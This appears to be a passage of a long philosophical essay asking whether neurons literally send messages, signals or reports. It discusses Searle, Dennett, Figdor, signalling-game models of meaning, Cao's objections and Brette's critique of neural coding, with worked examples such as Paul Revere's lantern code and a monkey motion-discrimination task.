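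Searle concludes that the brain, in its intrinsic operations, "does no information processing", because, unlike a computer, it has no user to interpret what it does. When a car comes towards someone, light sets off chemical and electrical reactions in the retina that eventually lead to the experience of seeing a car. That experience is about the car whether or not anyone interprets it. A computer model of vision might instead print the sentence "There is a car coming toward me", which means something only to a reader.

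The three objections differ over what the mistake is. Bennett and Hacker would correct "the cell sees motion" to "the monkey sees motion", and they criticise Searle for holding that consciousness belongs to the brain. McGinn would correct "neurons send messages" to "people send messages with their neurons". Searle could let a scientist keep describing the cell as an information processor, as long as she did not mistake her description for a discovery about the cell.

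Searle's argument is strong against symbols but much weaker against signals. He grants that a heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks about it. A biologist can likewise be wrong about whether the rightward cell's spikes are a signal, with receivers that evolution or learning has fitted to them. It is also possible to calculate how many bits the spikes carry without treating them as symbols. Searle could reply that these are all just causes and effects, with no message among them. The disagreement would then be about whether causes with the right history can give content to a signal, which his argument about computers does not settle.

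### Dennett's simpler versions

In *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007), his reply to Bennett and Hacker, Daniel Dennett agrees that no part of a brain has a fully fledged belief or a pain. But he considers it an empirical fact that parts of brains do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing", and he thinks the likeness is close enough to justify stretching the words. A small child who says that her father is a doctor only sort of believes it, because she has little idea what a doctor is. Dennett suggests that a part of someone's brain can likewise sort of believe that there is an open door a few feet ahead.

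The weakened senses of "message" and "report" belong to a method of explanation in which the theorist divides an intelligent task into simpler ones, and divides those again, until the remaining tasks need no intelligence. Searle, who rejects the method, illustrates it with a machine that computes six times eight by adding six to itself repeatedly. The machine adds by operating on binary numerals, and at the lowest level it only prints and erases digits. The division is supposed to prevent a regress in which each inner reader of the brain's messages needs another reader inside it.

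Bennett and Hacker answer that the child can at least say things and point at things, which a piece of brain cannot do even a little. They joke that a brain is just as much a "sort of" ocean, since it has waves. But Dennett stretches the words to explain what the parts of the brain do, and nobody explains a brain by its likeness to the sea. Bennett and Hacker also ask whether sort of believing something gives a part of the brain a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action. This question is fair, because if Dennett's terms are to explain anything, he has to say which of the usual inferences from "believes" still hold.

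A neuroscientist could meet the demand for the rightward cell. She might say that the cell "sort of reports" motion because its firing varies with direction, other cells respond to the firing, and their responses help the monkey act. She would not suggest that the cell knows what motion is. Other scientists could then test each part of her claim, and the words "sort of" would add nothing to it.

### Figdor's literal reading

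Figdor, unlike Dennett and his critics, does not treat the human case as the standard. In *1. The Problem*, one of a series of posts about her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), she points out that scientific papers now describe fruit flies as deciding, neurons as having preferences and bacteria as conversing. She considers four readings of such sentences: as nonsense, as metaphor, as technical uses with a new meaning, and as literal uses that refer to the same capacity in every case. She defends the last, which she calls Literalism. She argues that our concepts of mental capacities are changing, as our concepts of physical substances changed with the periodic table. People learned what vision is from their own case, but the mantis shrimp really sees too, even though its eyes differ from ours.

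Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, explains how science could revise a word like "decide". Equations of angular momentum tell physicists whether something is rotating, whether it is a planet, a ballerina or an atomic nucleus. She thinks mathematical models of behaviour can do the same for mental capacities. In the drift-diffusion model of a choice between two options, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two thresholds, and the subject then responds. In its simplest form, with the starting point midway between the thresholds, the probability of a correct response is

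P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2va/s²))

where v is the average rate at which evidence accumulates, a the distance from the starting point to either threshold, and s the size of the noise. If the pictures are so blurred that v is zero, the subject is right half the time. Raising the thresholds makes responses more accurate but slower.

Psychologists developed the model for people. In 2014 DasGupta and colleagues applied it to fruit flies choosing between two concentrations of an odour. The flies were slower and less accurate when the concentrations were closer together, as the model predicts, and flies with a mutation in a gene called FoxP took longer to reach similar accuracy. Figdor counts this as evidence that flies make decisions in the same sense that people do. Since scientists can also apply such models to parts of animals, she sees no reason in principle why a neuron could not share a capacity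 with the animal it belongs to.

Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, objects that the same equation can fit two different kinds of thing. Like Richmond, she gives the example that fluid equations describe traffic, which is not a fluid. She adds that other models of decision-making, in which a person retrieves options from memory and picks a strategy for comparing them, do not fit flies. Figdor regards such models as biased towards humans, but Drayson replies that the drift-diffusion model began with humans too. Figdor also admits that if the equations happened to fit a body of water, scientists would have good reasons to deny that the water was deciding. Since Figdor allows other evidence to overrule the equations for water, she has to allow it for flies and neurons too.

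Literalism would not settle the question about the rightward cell because, as Figdor explains in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, it is a view about what the sentences mean and does not guarantee that they are true. "The cell reports rightward motion" could be literal and false. Her leading examples are also about deciding and preferring. To extend "report" in the same way, a scientist would need a model of reporting. The nearest candidates are signalling games, which are mathematical models of how senders and receivers come to coordinate.

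### Interests without persons

According to Rathkopf, most philosophers of mind and language now reject the premise that only persons can process information. Many naturalists, who want to explain meaning as part of the natural world, keep the weaker requirement that a signal has meaning only if some interest justifies the response to it.

Rathkopf's example is quorum sensing. Some bacteria release a molecule that affects their neighbours, and when enough of them are crowded together they begin to act collectively, for instance by forming a biofilm, a layer of cells that sticks to a surface where nutrients are likely to keep arriving. The bacteria have no knowledge or intentions, and they never agreed on a convention. They do have interests in an evolutionary sense, because those that respond well to the molecule tend to survive and reproduce. If the molecule has meaning, meaning does not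 require persons.

The example does not rebut the charge about parts and wholes, because a bacterium is a whole organism. Rathkopf doubts that neurons have interests. Most neurons do not divide, so they leave no lineages on which natural selection could act. But when he states the requirement, he does not specify whose interest must justify the response. A heart cell's contractions serve the animal even though the cell has no descendants of its own to benefit. Similarly, the monkey's interest in seeing what moves could justify other cells' responses to the rightward cell. Rathkopf's point that one neuron contributes little to behaviour is a more serious obstacle, and it suggests looking for content in groups of cells.

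Serving an interest is not enough for meaning. Kidneys serve an organism's interests, but their activity doesn't mean anything. The naturalist requirement removes the objection that neurons cannot send messages or make reports because they are not persons, but a neuroscientist still needs a reason to think that the spikes have content.

### What the words must lose

When a lookout on a ship shouts "Boat to the right!", her shout is both a message and a report. It involves several things that a neuroscientist must say are absent when she uses either word about a cell.

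| The lookout | The rightward cell |
|---|---|
| Intention: she shouts in order to tell the crew about the boat. | The cell has no purpose in mind, although its spikes may have a function in the monkey's life. |
| Understanding: she and the crew know what a boat is. | Neither the cell nor the cells that respond to it know what motion is. |
| Responsibility: she vouches for what she shouts, and the captain can ask for her reasons or blame her for a mistake. | The cell cannot vouch for anything, lie, give reasons or take back what it has done. |

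"Report" implies more than "message" does, because someone who reports a fire normally vouches for it, while a postman can deliver a message without vouching for it. A neuroscientist who uses these words without such implications can still ask whether the spikes have a content and whether that content can be false. Bennett and Hacker may say that she has changed the subject, but they allow new technical concepts, and their argument gives no reason why this one must fail.

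She does have to distinguish the cell's "reports" from the monkey's. In many motion experiments, a monkey learns to indicate which way the dots moved by looking at one of two targets, and researchers say that the monkey reports the direction. But they can also record direction-tuned spikes in MT while a monkey is anaesthetised. The rightward cell could then fire at 40 spikes a second while the monkey reported nothing.

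## When neural activity counts as a signal

The rightward cell's spikes are a signal only if evolution, development or learning has fitted the cells that send and receive them to work together. Affecting other cells isn't enough, because every cause has some effect. Philosophers use a model from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study how this fit can arise. In later versions of the model, neither the sender nor the receiver has to understand or intend anything.

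### The lantern code

The model comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who defended the idea of conventional meaning in *Convention* (1969). *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) describes Lewis's starting example, Paul Revere's lantern code in the American War of Independence. The sexton of a Boston church could see whether British troops were coming by land or by sea, but he could respond only by hanging lanterns in the tower. Revere could organise the defence but could see only the lanterns. One lantern meant land and two meant sea.

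To turn this into a game, suppose that land and sea are equally likely and that Revere can guard either the road or the shore. Both men get a payoff of 1 if he guards the right place and 0 if he doesn't. The sexton's rule assigns a number of lanterns to each route, and Revere's rule assigns a place to each number of lanterns. Each man has four possible rules, which makes sixteen pairs. Here are five of them, with the mutual information between the lanterns and the route:

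| Sexton's rule | Revere's rule | Right place guarded | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | One: road. Two: shore | Always | 1 bit |
| Two for land, one for sea | Two: road. One: shore | Always | 1 bit |
| One for land, two for sea | One: shore. Two: road | Never | 1 bit |
| One for land, two for sea | Road, whatever the lanterns | Half the time | 1 bit |
| Always one | Road, whatever the lanterns | Half the time | 0 bits |

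When the two rules match, Revere guards the right place every time. Lewis called such a pair of rules a signalling system, and this game has two. Two other pairs always fail, and the remaining twelve succeed half the time, which is no better than guessing. If the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere always guards the road, neither man can improve the result by changing his rule alone. If the sexton varied his signals, Revere would ignore them, and if Revere watched the tower, he would learn nothing because the signal never changes.

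A measurement of mutual information cannot show that something is a signal, because it doesn't depend on what the receiver does. If the sexton hangs one number of lanterns when the troops come by land and another when they come by sea, the lanterns carry 1 bit about the troops' route, however Paul Revere responds to them. But his response determines whether the defence always succeeds, always fails or does no better than chance.

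A single lantern means "by land" under one convention and "by sea" under the other, and nothing about a lantern suits it better to either meaning. The meaning comes from the two men's rules together. If the sexton uses one lantern for land and Revere takes it to mean sea, they have no shared meaning for it at all. (In such a simple game, one lantern could just as well mean "Guard the road!" as "They are coming by land".)

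### Conventions without intentions

Lewis assumed that each player is rational and knows what the other wants. Godfrey-Smith says in his *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals* that this limited the model's influence on philosophers who wanted to explain meaning as part of the natural world, because the players already have thoughts about things.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms removed the assumption in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) by replacing rational choice with natural selection. Imagine a large population in which each animal inherits one rule for sending and one for receiving. The animals meet at random, and those with higher payoffs leave more offspring. Artiga, in *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, gives the usual equation for how the population changes:

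dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − Φ)

where xᵢ is the proportion of animals of type i, fᵢ is their average payoff, and Φ is the average payoff in the whole population.

Suppose 60% of the animals follow one signalling system and 40% follow the other. An animal always succeeds with its own type and always fails with the other, so the average payoffs are 0.6 and 0.4, and the population average is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The larger group's share of the population grows at a rate of 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.52) = 0.048, and the smaller group's share shrinks at the same rate. The larger group's advantage increases as it grows, until nearly every animal follows the same convention. If the starting proportions were reversed, the other convention would spread instead, although neither is better than the other.

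If the two states are equally likely, a population that starts with a mixture of all sixteen pairs of rules will also almost always end up with one of the two signalling systems. These systems are the only pairs of rules that, when common, make any animal that departs from them do worse than the rest. Learning can have a similar effect within a lifetime if individuals repeat what succeeded and drop what failed.

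In sender-receiver models, receivers' past responses help explain why senders behave as they do. Godfrey-Smith uses this feedback in *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms* to distinguish signals from what biologists call cues. Dark clouds are a cue because a farmer can use them to predict rain, but people's responses to clouds play no part in why they form.

Ruth Millikan had developed a related theory in 1984. It is a form of teleosemantics, the view that meaning depends on biological functions, and it requires a producer and a consumer shaped to cooperate. In Artiga's formulation, a state is a representation if it comes between a sender and a receiver, the sender has the function of producing it when a certain condition holds, and the receiver has the function of responding in a certain way when it occurs. "Function" has the same evolutionary sense here as in Rathkopf's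 account. Meerkats, for example, give different alarm calls for mammals, snakes and birds, and each call prompts a different response. On Millikan's view, the call given for snakes represents a snake because the response to it helped earlier meerkats escape from snakes.

Cooperation usually requires that the sender and receiver have roughly the same interests. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe a computer search through hundreds of thousands of games with three states. The degree of common interest strongly predicted whether informative signals could persist, though such signals also persisted in a few games where the sender and receiver ranked the acts in opposite orders in every state. Conflict is a smaller problem inside an animal, because its cells mostly survive or die together. Identifying which cells are senders and which are receivers is a harder problem.

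### Who plays which part in the brain

Shea (2014), in *Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors*, discusses a task with a candidate for every role in the game. A macaque watches a cloud of dots, some moving in one direction and the rest at random, and earns juice by moving its eyes in the shared direction. In the model Shea describes, cells in a later area, the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), add up the activity of MT cells over time, and the result determines the eye movement.

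| Part in the game | Lantern code | Motion task |
|---|---|---|
| State | Troops come by land or by sea | Dots drift right or left |
| Sender | The sexton | The rightward cell, or a group of MT cells |
| Signal | One lantern or two | Spikes |
| Receiver | Revere | An LIP cell, or everything from LIP to the eye muscles |
| Act | Guarding the road or the shore | A change in the LIP cell's firing, or an eye movement |
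| Payoff | A successful defence | Juice for the monkey |

If the receiver is a cell in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), its only act is to fire more or less, and it doesn't receive the juice reward. The act and the payoff fit the sender-receiver game better if the receiver is everything from LIP to the muscles, but Planer and Godfrey-Smith warn that a receiver is not just everything downstream of a signal.

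The juice reward can't explain the whole fit between MT and LIP either. Monkeys had direction-tuned MT cells before anyone trained them to watch dots, so evolution or development must have shaped MT, the sender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives processing information about motion as an example of a function of MT, and says that supporters of these theories usually trace functions to natural selection or a similar process. If MT had no such function, and training had merely taught LIP to use MT's activity, that activity would be a cue, like the clouds.

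Artiga quotes Godfrey-Smith's further worry that, in a large network, any neuron's firing might be a signal, the receipt of one or the sending of another, depending on how one divides up the network. Artiga replies that neuroscientists already investigate such divisions. For example, they disagree about the roles of the occipital and fusiform face areas. Some think that the occipital area detects a face and sends its output to the fusiform area, which identifies whose face it is. Others think that the fusiform area makes a rough categorisation and the occipital area then analyses the details. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still tell that they are looking at a face, which supports the second hypothesis. Scientists can therefore find out which area affects which, but they would need other evidence that either area has the function of sending anything.

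Planer and Godfrey-Smith conclude that being a sender-receiver system is a matter of degree. The earliest neurons may have done little more than carry activity quickly from one part of a body to another, which is roughly what the lanterns did for the sexton. Later neurons also filter and combine their inputs and create new patterns of activity, which makes it harder to separate a signal from its users. Short pathways are closer to the sender-receiver game. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives the example of dragonfly neurons called TSDNs, which seem to have the function of firing when prey such as a mosquito is around. These cells connect almost directly to the muscles that steer the dragonfly's flight, whereas several stages separate the rightward cell from the monkey's eye muscles.

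### Cao's case against the single neuron

Rosa Cao, who later defended modest neural codes with Rathkopf, argued in 2012 that signalling between single neurons is at best weakly semantic, meaning that the signals have little if any content for the cells that receive them. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A receiver gets semantic information from a signal only if it is competent, meaning that it can use the signal to gain rewards from its environment.
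2. The receiver must also be flexible in how it responds to the signal.
3. A single neuron scarcely meets either condition.
4. Signalling at the level of single neurons is therefore only weakly semantic at best.

She allows that spikes may carry a lot of information in Shannon's sense. Both of her conditions make sense in the lantern game. Revere's rule persists because following it is beneficial, and the lanterns' meaning is conventional only because he could have responded to them differently.

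Cao argues that a neuron lacks competence because it has almost no contact with the outside world. In a passage that Artiga quotes, she writes that the world in which a neuron can act "consists entirely of more neurons and the supporting cells around them". Most groups of sensory neurons have the same limitation, because their activity is not enough to cause a movement. A group is fully competent only if it completes the path from the senses to the muscles. Cao thinks that in animals like us, only the whole cognitive system does this.

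Flexibility is harder to judge. Revere could see one lantern and choose not to act, but a neuron can't choose to ignore a spike that arrives at one of its synapses, the junctions between neurons. Still, a neuron can have up to 100,000 synaptic inputs, and whether it fires depends on many of them, so the same spike can have different effects at different times. Learning can also change the strength of a synapse. A neuron is therefore flexible to some extent, but whether it is flexible enough depends on how much flexibility Cao's second premise requires.

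Rathkopf doubts that neurons have evolutionary interests, since most leave no lineages. This strengthens the case against competence, because it is unclear what would count as a reward for such a cell. Rathkopf also appeals to Dennett's "intentional stance", which predicts what an animal will do by treating it as a rational agent. On this view, attributing a content to one of the animal's states is justified if it improves the predictions. Attributing "rightward motion here" to the spikes of one cell would rarely improve them, because a great many other cells also contribute to what the monkey does.

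The small contribution of one cell doesn't rule out its firing having a definite role. A single ballot is a vote for a particular candidate because the rules for counting give it that role, even though it barely helps predict who will win the election. So even if a cell's firing has a definite role, watching the monkey may be a poor way to discover what it contributes.

Cao's argument also concerns content, so it bears more directly on whether spikes are messages than on whether they are signals. A spike can be a signal without meeting her two conditions. But the selection or learning that adapts sender and receiver to each other must favour some ways of responding over others, so a signal still needs something like a payoff.

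### Whose payoff counts

Cao describes several rewards that neurons can receive. After a burst of activity that uses a lot of energy, support cells called astrocytes provide more lactate, which feeds the neurons. When two connected cells are active together, the connection between them can become stronger, a change called long-term potentiation. A neuron can also benefit from belonging to a group that performs well, or from helping the animal reproduce, which makes neurons of the same type more common in later generations.

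Artiga uses this list to answer the doubt about payoffs. In evolutionary models, he says, a payoff measures how likely a strategy is to persist, and it usually doesn't matter whether the same individual keeps the strategy or its offspring inherit it. If he is right, neurons don't need offspring for these models to apply to them. Learning could strengthen some synapses and weaken others according to their effects, and this would be a form of selection within one brain.

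In the lantern game, the payoff depends on whether the act suits the state of the world, but some of these rewards do not. Astrocytes supply lactate after a burst of activity regardless of which way the dots were moving, and two cells that fire together by mistake can still strengthen their connection. Selection among synapses can produce signalling about the world only if success in the world affects which connections strengthen, as it does when an animal learns from rewards.

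In a later paper, *Signaling in the Brain* (2014), Cao asks whether neurons are the right units. If the brain's function is to process signals, its functional units are whatever sends and receives them. She suggests that synapses fit the picture of spikes as signals better than neurons do, and that astrocytes may be signalling too. One advantage of synapses is that each usually joins a single sender to a single receiver, whereas a neuron may have thousands of both. But a synapse is even less able than a neuron to gain anything by acting on the world. A larger group of cells is better able to do so, but its boundaries are harder to define.

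The model allows a receiver to have many senders. Skyrms analysed a game with four states and two senders. One sender can tell only whether the state is among the first two or the last two, and the other only whether its number is odd or even. If the states are equally likely, each sender can supply 1 bit. A receiver that relied on one sender would be right half the time, but with both it can always be right. Artiga compares this with how the brain locates sounds. Cells in the medial superior olive, a structure in the brainstem, receive input from both ears and respond most strongly when the two inputs coincide. The paths from the ears differ in length from cell to cell, so each cell responds best to a particular delay between the ears, and hence to sounds from a particular direction. Input from one ear would not be enough to identify that direction. Similarly, the rightward cell could be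 a sender even though its spikes are useful only when combined with those of other cells.

The model also allows a receiver that is cut off from the world. Suppose Revere cannot see the tower, so a boy who can see it rings a bell once or twice for him. The boy never sees the troops and doesn't guard anything. All three can still settle on a perfect convention, as long as the success of the defence affects whether each of them keeps to his rule. An LIP cell is much like the boy. It doesn't need to receive the juice itself if the juice changes how its synapses work.

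Shea bases content on the function of the whole system. In the motion task, learning stabilises an arrangement inside the monkey because that arrangement earns juice. The content of each internal state is the part of its information that helps explain this success. On the account Shea favours, LIP activity represents how probable each direction of motion is, because this is what lets the monkey choose where to look. The activity also correlates with the light on the retina, the firing of MT cells and the area the moving dots cover, but none of these is its content. Shea denies that each stage in the brain has to be the consumer of the one before it.

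This is a good answer to the demand that every receiver earn its own reward. Artiga notes that storing bile is the gallbladder's function even though it can do its job only if the liver and small intestine do theirs. In the same way, the rightward cell can have the function of responding to motion as part of a system that only succeeds as a whole. Cao could accept this and still hold that the content belongs to the whole animal. To go further, Shea has to claim that attributing contents to the internal stages explains the animal's success better than a purely causal description does. Frances Egan has challenged the later version of his account, in Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), on this point, arguing that it leaves content with no explanatory role.

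Shea's method may also leave more than one possible content. The experiment rewarded every direction equally, so LIP activity could represent either the probability of each direction or the reward to expect from looking that way. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by giving more juice for some directions than for others. The problem would be more serious if several incompatible accounts of the computation always explained the monkey's success equally well, but Shea knows of no good argument that they would.

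If parts of the brain can inherit functions in this way, signals are very common. *Liberal Representationalism* (Artiga 2016) accepts this result and also calls the signals representations. For example, some structures in the thalamus, through which visual input reaches the cortex, have the function of firing in a particular pattern when a dark spot appears in one region of the visual field. Structures in the primary visual cortex have the function of using this activity, for instance to find edges. The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that once scientists have explained what such sensory states discriminate and what biological function this serves, saying that the states can be accurate or inaccurate adds nothing. His objection doesn't affect the weaker claim that the thalamic activity is a signal, because a full account of what the activity discriminates, and of how the cortex has come to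 use it, already describes a signal.

### A spike, a rate or a pattern

Even when the sender and the receiver are clear, it may be unclear what the signal is. Revere distinguishes one lantern from two but ignores the colour of the glass, so the colour is not part of the signal. In an example from Planer and Godfrey-Smith, signs are made of a's and b's, and the receiver attends only to the ratio between them. The order of the letters makes no difference to the receiver, even if an outside observer could learn something from it. Similarly, if the cells that receive the rightward cell's spikes respond only to the number that arrive within a short period, the exact timing of the spikes is not part of the signal. The experimenter measures 40 spikes a second, but a receiving cell may well respond long before a second has passed.

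Shea looks beyond the single cell because a cell is poor at distinguishing directions close to the one it prefers, where its tuning curve is nearly flat. The tuning formula given earlier matches the width reported for marmosets if k is about 4.3. With that value, turning the motion 5 degrees away from a cell's preferred direction lowers its response by less than 2% of its peak. If the motion is already 30 degrees away, a further turn of 5 degrees lowers the response from about 56% of the peak to 46%. A receiver that used only the cell with the best-matching preference would therefore miss much of the available information. Shea therefore assigns the content to the pattern of firing across the population. He thinks the link between the pattern and the content is direct enough if a weighted sum of the firing rates can recover the content.

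A pattern of activity across a population of neurons also needs a receiver to count as a signal. Edwards (2016), in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input*, imagines a million cells in the visual cortex, of which 73,456 are active. Perhaps only 6,228 of the active cells connect to each cell in some group in the temporal lobe. No receiving cell gets the whole pattern, and Edwards holds that a signal which nothing receives is not a signal. He concludes, contrary to Cao, that the consumers are individual cells, and that one pattern of firing gives them many different representations. He is right that a single cell can respond only to the spikes it receives, but a group of cells may respond jointly to a pattern that none of them receives in full. Neuroscientists use the term "communication subspace" for the patterns of activity in one area that affect another.

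In *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Caitlin Mace argues that it is especially difficult to identify the vehicle of a representation, the physical structure or process that has the content. Researchers have proposed molecules, synapses and groups of neurons as the vehicles of engrams, the neural representations that learning leaves behind and that animals use when they remember. If a researcher includes a few more neurons in such a group, it is unclear whether they have described the same vehicle better or described a new one. Where researchers draw the boundary often depends on how precise their instruments are. The candidates are also hard to distinguish experimentally, because changing the activity of a group of neurons also changes its synapses and molecules.

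Researchers can make a vehicle easier to find again by describing it more coarsely, for instance as the percentage of neurons active in a region. But such a description leaves out which neurons were active and which synapses changed, so researchers cannot use it to rule out the other candidates. Scientists normally deal with such uncertainty by studying the same thing with several methods. Mace argues that this does not work for vehicles, because researchers would first have to know what should count as the same vehicle. She recommends being pragmatic about vehicles and doubts that neuroscientists are discovering the brain's own units.

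Her argument is stronger for stored memories than for MT activity during the motion task. An engram may have no visible effect for months, whereas MT spikes affect other cells within milliseconds. Researchers can also ask which differences between spike trains change the response. Mace herself, replying to a reader, says that neural representations have properties that a downstream area is sensitive to. By this standard, two spike trains are the same signal to a receiver if it always responds to them in the same way. If one area responds to the number of spikes and another to their timing, the rightward cell can send two different signals with the same spikes.

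## Messages, codes and the question of who reads them

A message, unlike a signal, needs a receiver that recovers its content. Among people, someone must read or hear the message and know the code. Neuroscientists who say that the rightward cell encodes the direction of the dots often add that some other part of the brain decodes it. In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, Brette (2018) argues that this second claim doesn't follow from the first, and that coding is therefore a poor basis for theories of how brains work. More than two dozen commentaries appeared with his article, and the dispute over heart cells comes from his response to them.

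### Correspondence, cause and representation

Brette finds three ideas in the word "code". Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, list them as correspondence, representation and causality. In the technical sense, a code is only a correspondence, such as 40 spikes a second for rightward motion and 10 for leftward. In the causal sense, the coded activity also affects what the brain does next. In the representational sense, the activity stands for the direction of the dots, for the monkey as well as for the experimenter.

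Brette accepts that experiments establish correspondences. An experimenter shows the monkey the dots, counts the spikes and draws a tuning curve. But the curve doesn't imply that "LIP decodes the direction from MT and uses it to choose an eye movement", which is a claim about causes and representations. A cell with a severed fibre could have the same curve. The curve also relates the spikes to something the experimenter controlled but the monkey cannot check independently. In Brette's view, "a neuron encodes a stimulus" can pass as a literal description of a correlation, but the claim that the brain decodes, reads or interprets the code is metaphorical.

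He also doubts that the quantities in published codes could be causes. A firing rate is an average over time, whereas other cells respond to individual spikes. He still holds this view, and a summary of his 2026 book, *The brain, in theory*, describes firing rates as rates of events, not states of the brain. The objection is sound for a count over a whole second but weaker for short periods. A cell that adds up its inputs over a few hundredths of a second fires more readily when more spikes arrive in that time, so it responds to something like a rate.

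### Thirty spikes in two experiments

Brette's main evidence against the representational sense is that a code often depends on details of the experiment that the spikes don't carry. One of his examples comes from hearing. A sound from the left is louder at the left ear, and many mammals use this difference to locate high-pitched sounds. In the lateral superior olive, in the brainstem, researchers found cells whose firing rate changes steadily with the difference, and concluded that the cells encode it. But these cells are also sensitive to the sound's overall loudness, its mix of frequencies and the delay between the ears.

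Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that a cell's spike count is

n = 20 + 2d + ½(L − 60)

where d is how much louder the sound is at the nearer ear and L is its overall level, both in decibels. One laboratory plays every sound at 60 decibels. The last term is then zero, and 30 spikes mean that d is 5, so the sound comes from one side. Another laboratory plays every sound at 80 decibels. There the last term is 10, and 30 spikes mean that d is 0, so the sound comes from straight ahead. Both laboratories can truthfully publish that the cell encodes d, and each can build a decoder that works on its own recordings. If the second laboratory borrowed the first one's decoder, every estimate would be 5 decibels too high. The correct reading of 30 spikes depends on the overall level, which the experimenters know but the spikes don't reveal.

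The obvious remedy is to use more cells. Suppose a second cell responds only to overall level, with a count of m = L/2. Then d = (n − m + 10)/2, which is correct in both laboratories. A third cell, excited by the first and inhibited by the second, could respond to the direction of the sound at any loudness. Two commentators proposed a remedy of this kind, and Brette replied that many cells are no better than one in this respect, because a list of numbers has no more structure than a single number. If one cell fires twice as fast as another, he argues, an observer notices that relation, but the rates don't represent it.

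This reply doesn't work for the third cell, which responds to the difference between the other two whether or not anyone is observing them. Adding cells therefore removes much of the dependence on experimental details, although each new detail, such as the mix of frequencies, may require more cells. But Brette is right that the formula for d isn't in the spike counts. A person can derive it from both the sounds and the spikes. In a brain, the connections to the third cell would need the right strengths, and the counts don't explain how they got them.

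### The regress of inner readers

A telegraph clerk can turn Morse code into English because she knows which letters the dots and dashes stand for. Suppose that a part of the monkey's brain does the clerk's job for the rightward cell. It would have to know that 40 spikes a second stand for rightward motion, and so it would already have to be able to represent rightward motion. But that ability is what the neural code was supposed to explain. If the explanation is that the inner clerk has messages of its own, then something must read those as well, and so on without end. The commentators Mirski and Bickhard, whom Brette quotes, conclude that explaining minds by codes is circular and leads to "an infinite regress of interpretive homunculi". (A homunculus is a little man inside the head.)

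Researchers sometimes accept the role of the little man, or homunculus, for themselves. In a book on the neural code, the biophysicist William Bialek and his co-authors wrote, "We place ourselves, inevitably, in the position of the homunculus" (quoted in *The mind-brain relationship and the perspective of meaning*, 2024). This does no harm in a laboratory, where a researcher can check her interpretation of the spikes against a record of the stimulus, but it becomes a problem when she assumes that the cells interpret the spikes as she does.

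The standard answer, which Dennett defends, is to divide tasks into smaller ones. Barack and Jaegle apply this method to coding, and they expect the lowest-level descriptions to be "completely bare of psychology". In the motion task, the monkey decides where to look. Some of its cells add up evidence for each direction, and each of those cells sums inputs that make it more or less likely to fire. At the last stage, electrical charge crosses a membrane. This requires no understanding, so no further reader is needed.

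This stops the regress, but it removes the readers' knowledge of the code along with their intelligence. A cell that sums its inputs does not know that they concern motion. Barack and Jaegle concede that "message contents still need to be determined", and dividing the task further won't determine them, so if the spikes have any content, it has to come from somewhere else.

Sender-receiver models suggest that the chain of readers ends in a receiver that responds appropriately to a signal without reading it. Like the boy who rings a bell for Revere, an LIP cell need not know the code if its connections persist because the monkey's choices succeed. This avoids an infinite regress, but doubts remain, including Cao's and Burge's, about whether a history of successful choices gives a signal any content.

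Brette ends the regress in a similar way. He proposes that representations are processes and approvingly quotes the neuroscientist Paul Cisek, who describes them as activity that "doesn't describe the world but instead mediates interaction with it". Brette's example is the stretch reflex. When something stretches a muscle, a sensory neuron fires and excites a motor neuron, the muscle contracts, and the stretch decreases. Researchers can explain why the muscle returns to a stable length by studying this loop, without looking for a code for stretch or a subtraction in the motor neuron. A supporter of Millikan could accept that explanation and still call the sensory neuron's spikes a signal, since the motor neuron's response to them presumably helped the animal's ancestors. Brette and the supporter of Millikan would disagree about whether the signal's content explains anything further.

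### What a decoder gives back

Brette has a separate argument against the word "decode". A decoder turns a signal back into the kind of thing the sender started with. The telegraph clerk produces words and the experimenter's statistical model produces a direction, such as "right" or "35 degrees", but an LIP cell that receives spikes from MT produces more spikes. Brette concludes that brains do not literally decode their own activity.

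He is right about single cells and most groups of them. The strongest exception is the whole path from the eye to the eye muscles. When dots move to the right, the eyes move to the right, so the path's output is a direction, though it is the direction of the eyes and not of the dots. But this path includes both the sender and the receiver, so calling all of it a decoder would leave no message travelling from one part of the brain to another.

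The argument does not affect signals, because the receiver of a signal need not decode it. Revere can go to the road without first writing down "by land". The argument does affect messages if "recovering" the content means reproducing it. A neuroscientist who calls the spikes a message has to mean something weaker than reproduction, that the receiving cells respond in a way that suits rightward motion and do so because of the signal's history.

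de-Wit, Ekroll and colleagues (2019), in *Is information theory, or the assumptions that surround it, holding back neuroscience?*, agree with much of Brette's complaint but blame the assumptions around information theory and not the theory itself. In their view, neuroscientists are not critical enough about what the receiver is. They would replace the question of what an experimenter can decode with the question of what the brain might be able to decode. Brette answers that this only moves the metaphor, since the brain's "reading" of its activity could be nothing other than more of that activity. The answer is fair to the word but not to the advice. Researchers can drop "decode" and ask which differences in MT firing change the response of the receiving cells.

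That question is partly mathematical, because some differences are harder for a single cell to respond to than others. Suppose that two MT cells cover different halves of the screen and that each fires 40 spikes a second for rightward motion and 10 for leftward. A simple receiving cell multiplies the two rates by weights a and b, adds the results and fires if the total exceeds a threshold T. With suitable weights it can detect rightward motion in either half, but it can't detect whether the two halves move the same way. To do so, it would need 40a + 40b and 10a + 10b both to exceed T, and 40a + 10b and 10a + 40b both to fall below T. This is impossible because each pair adds up to 50a + 50b, which would have to be both more than 2T and less than 2T.

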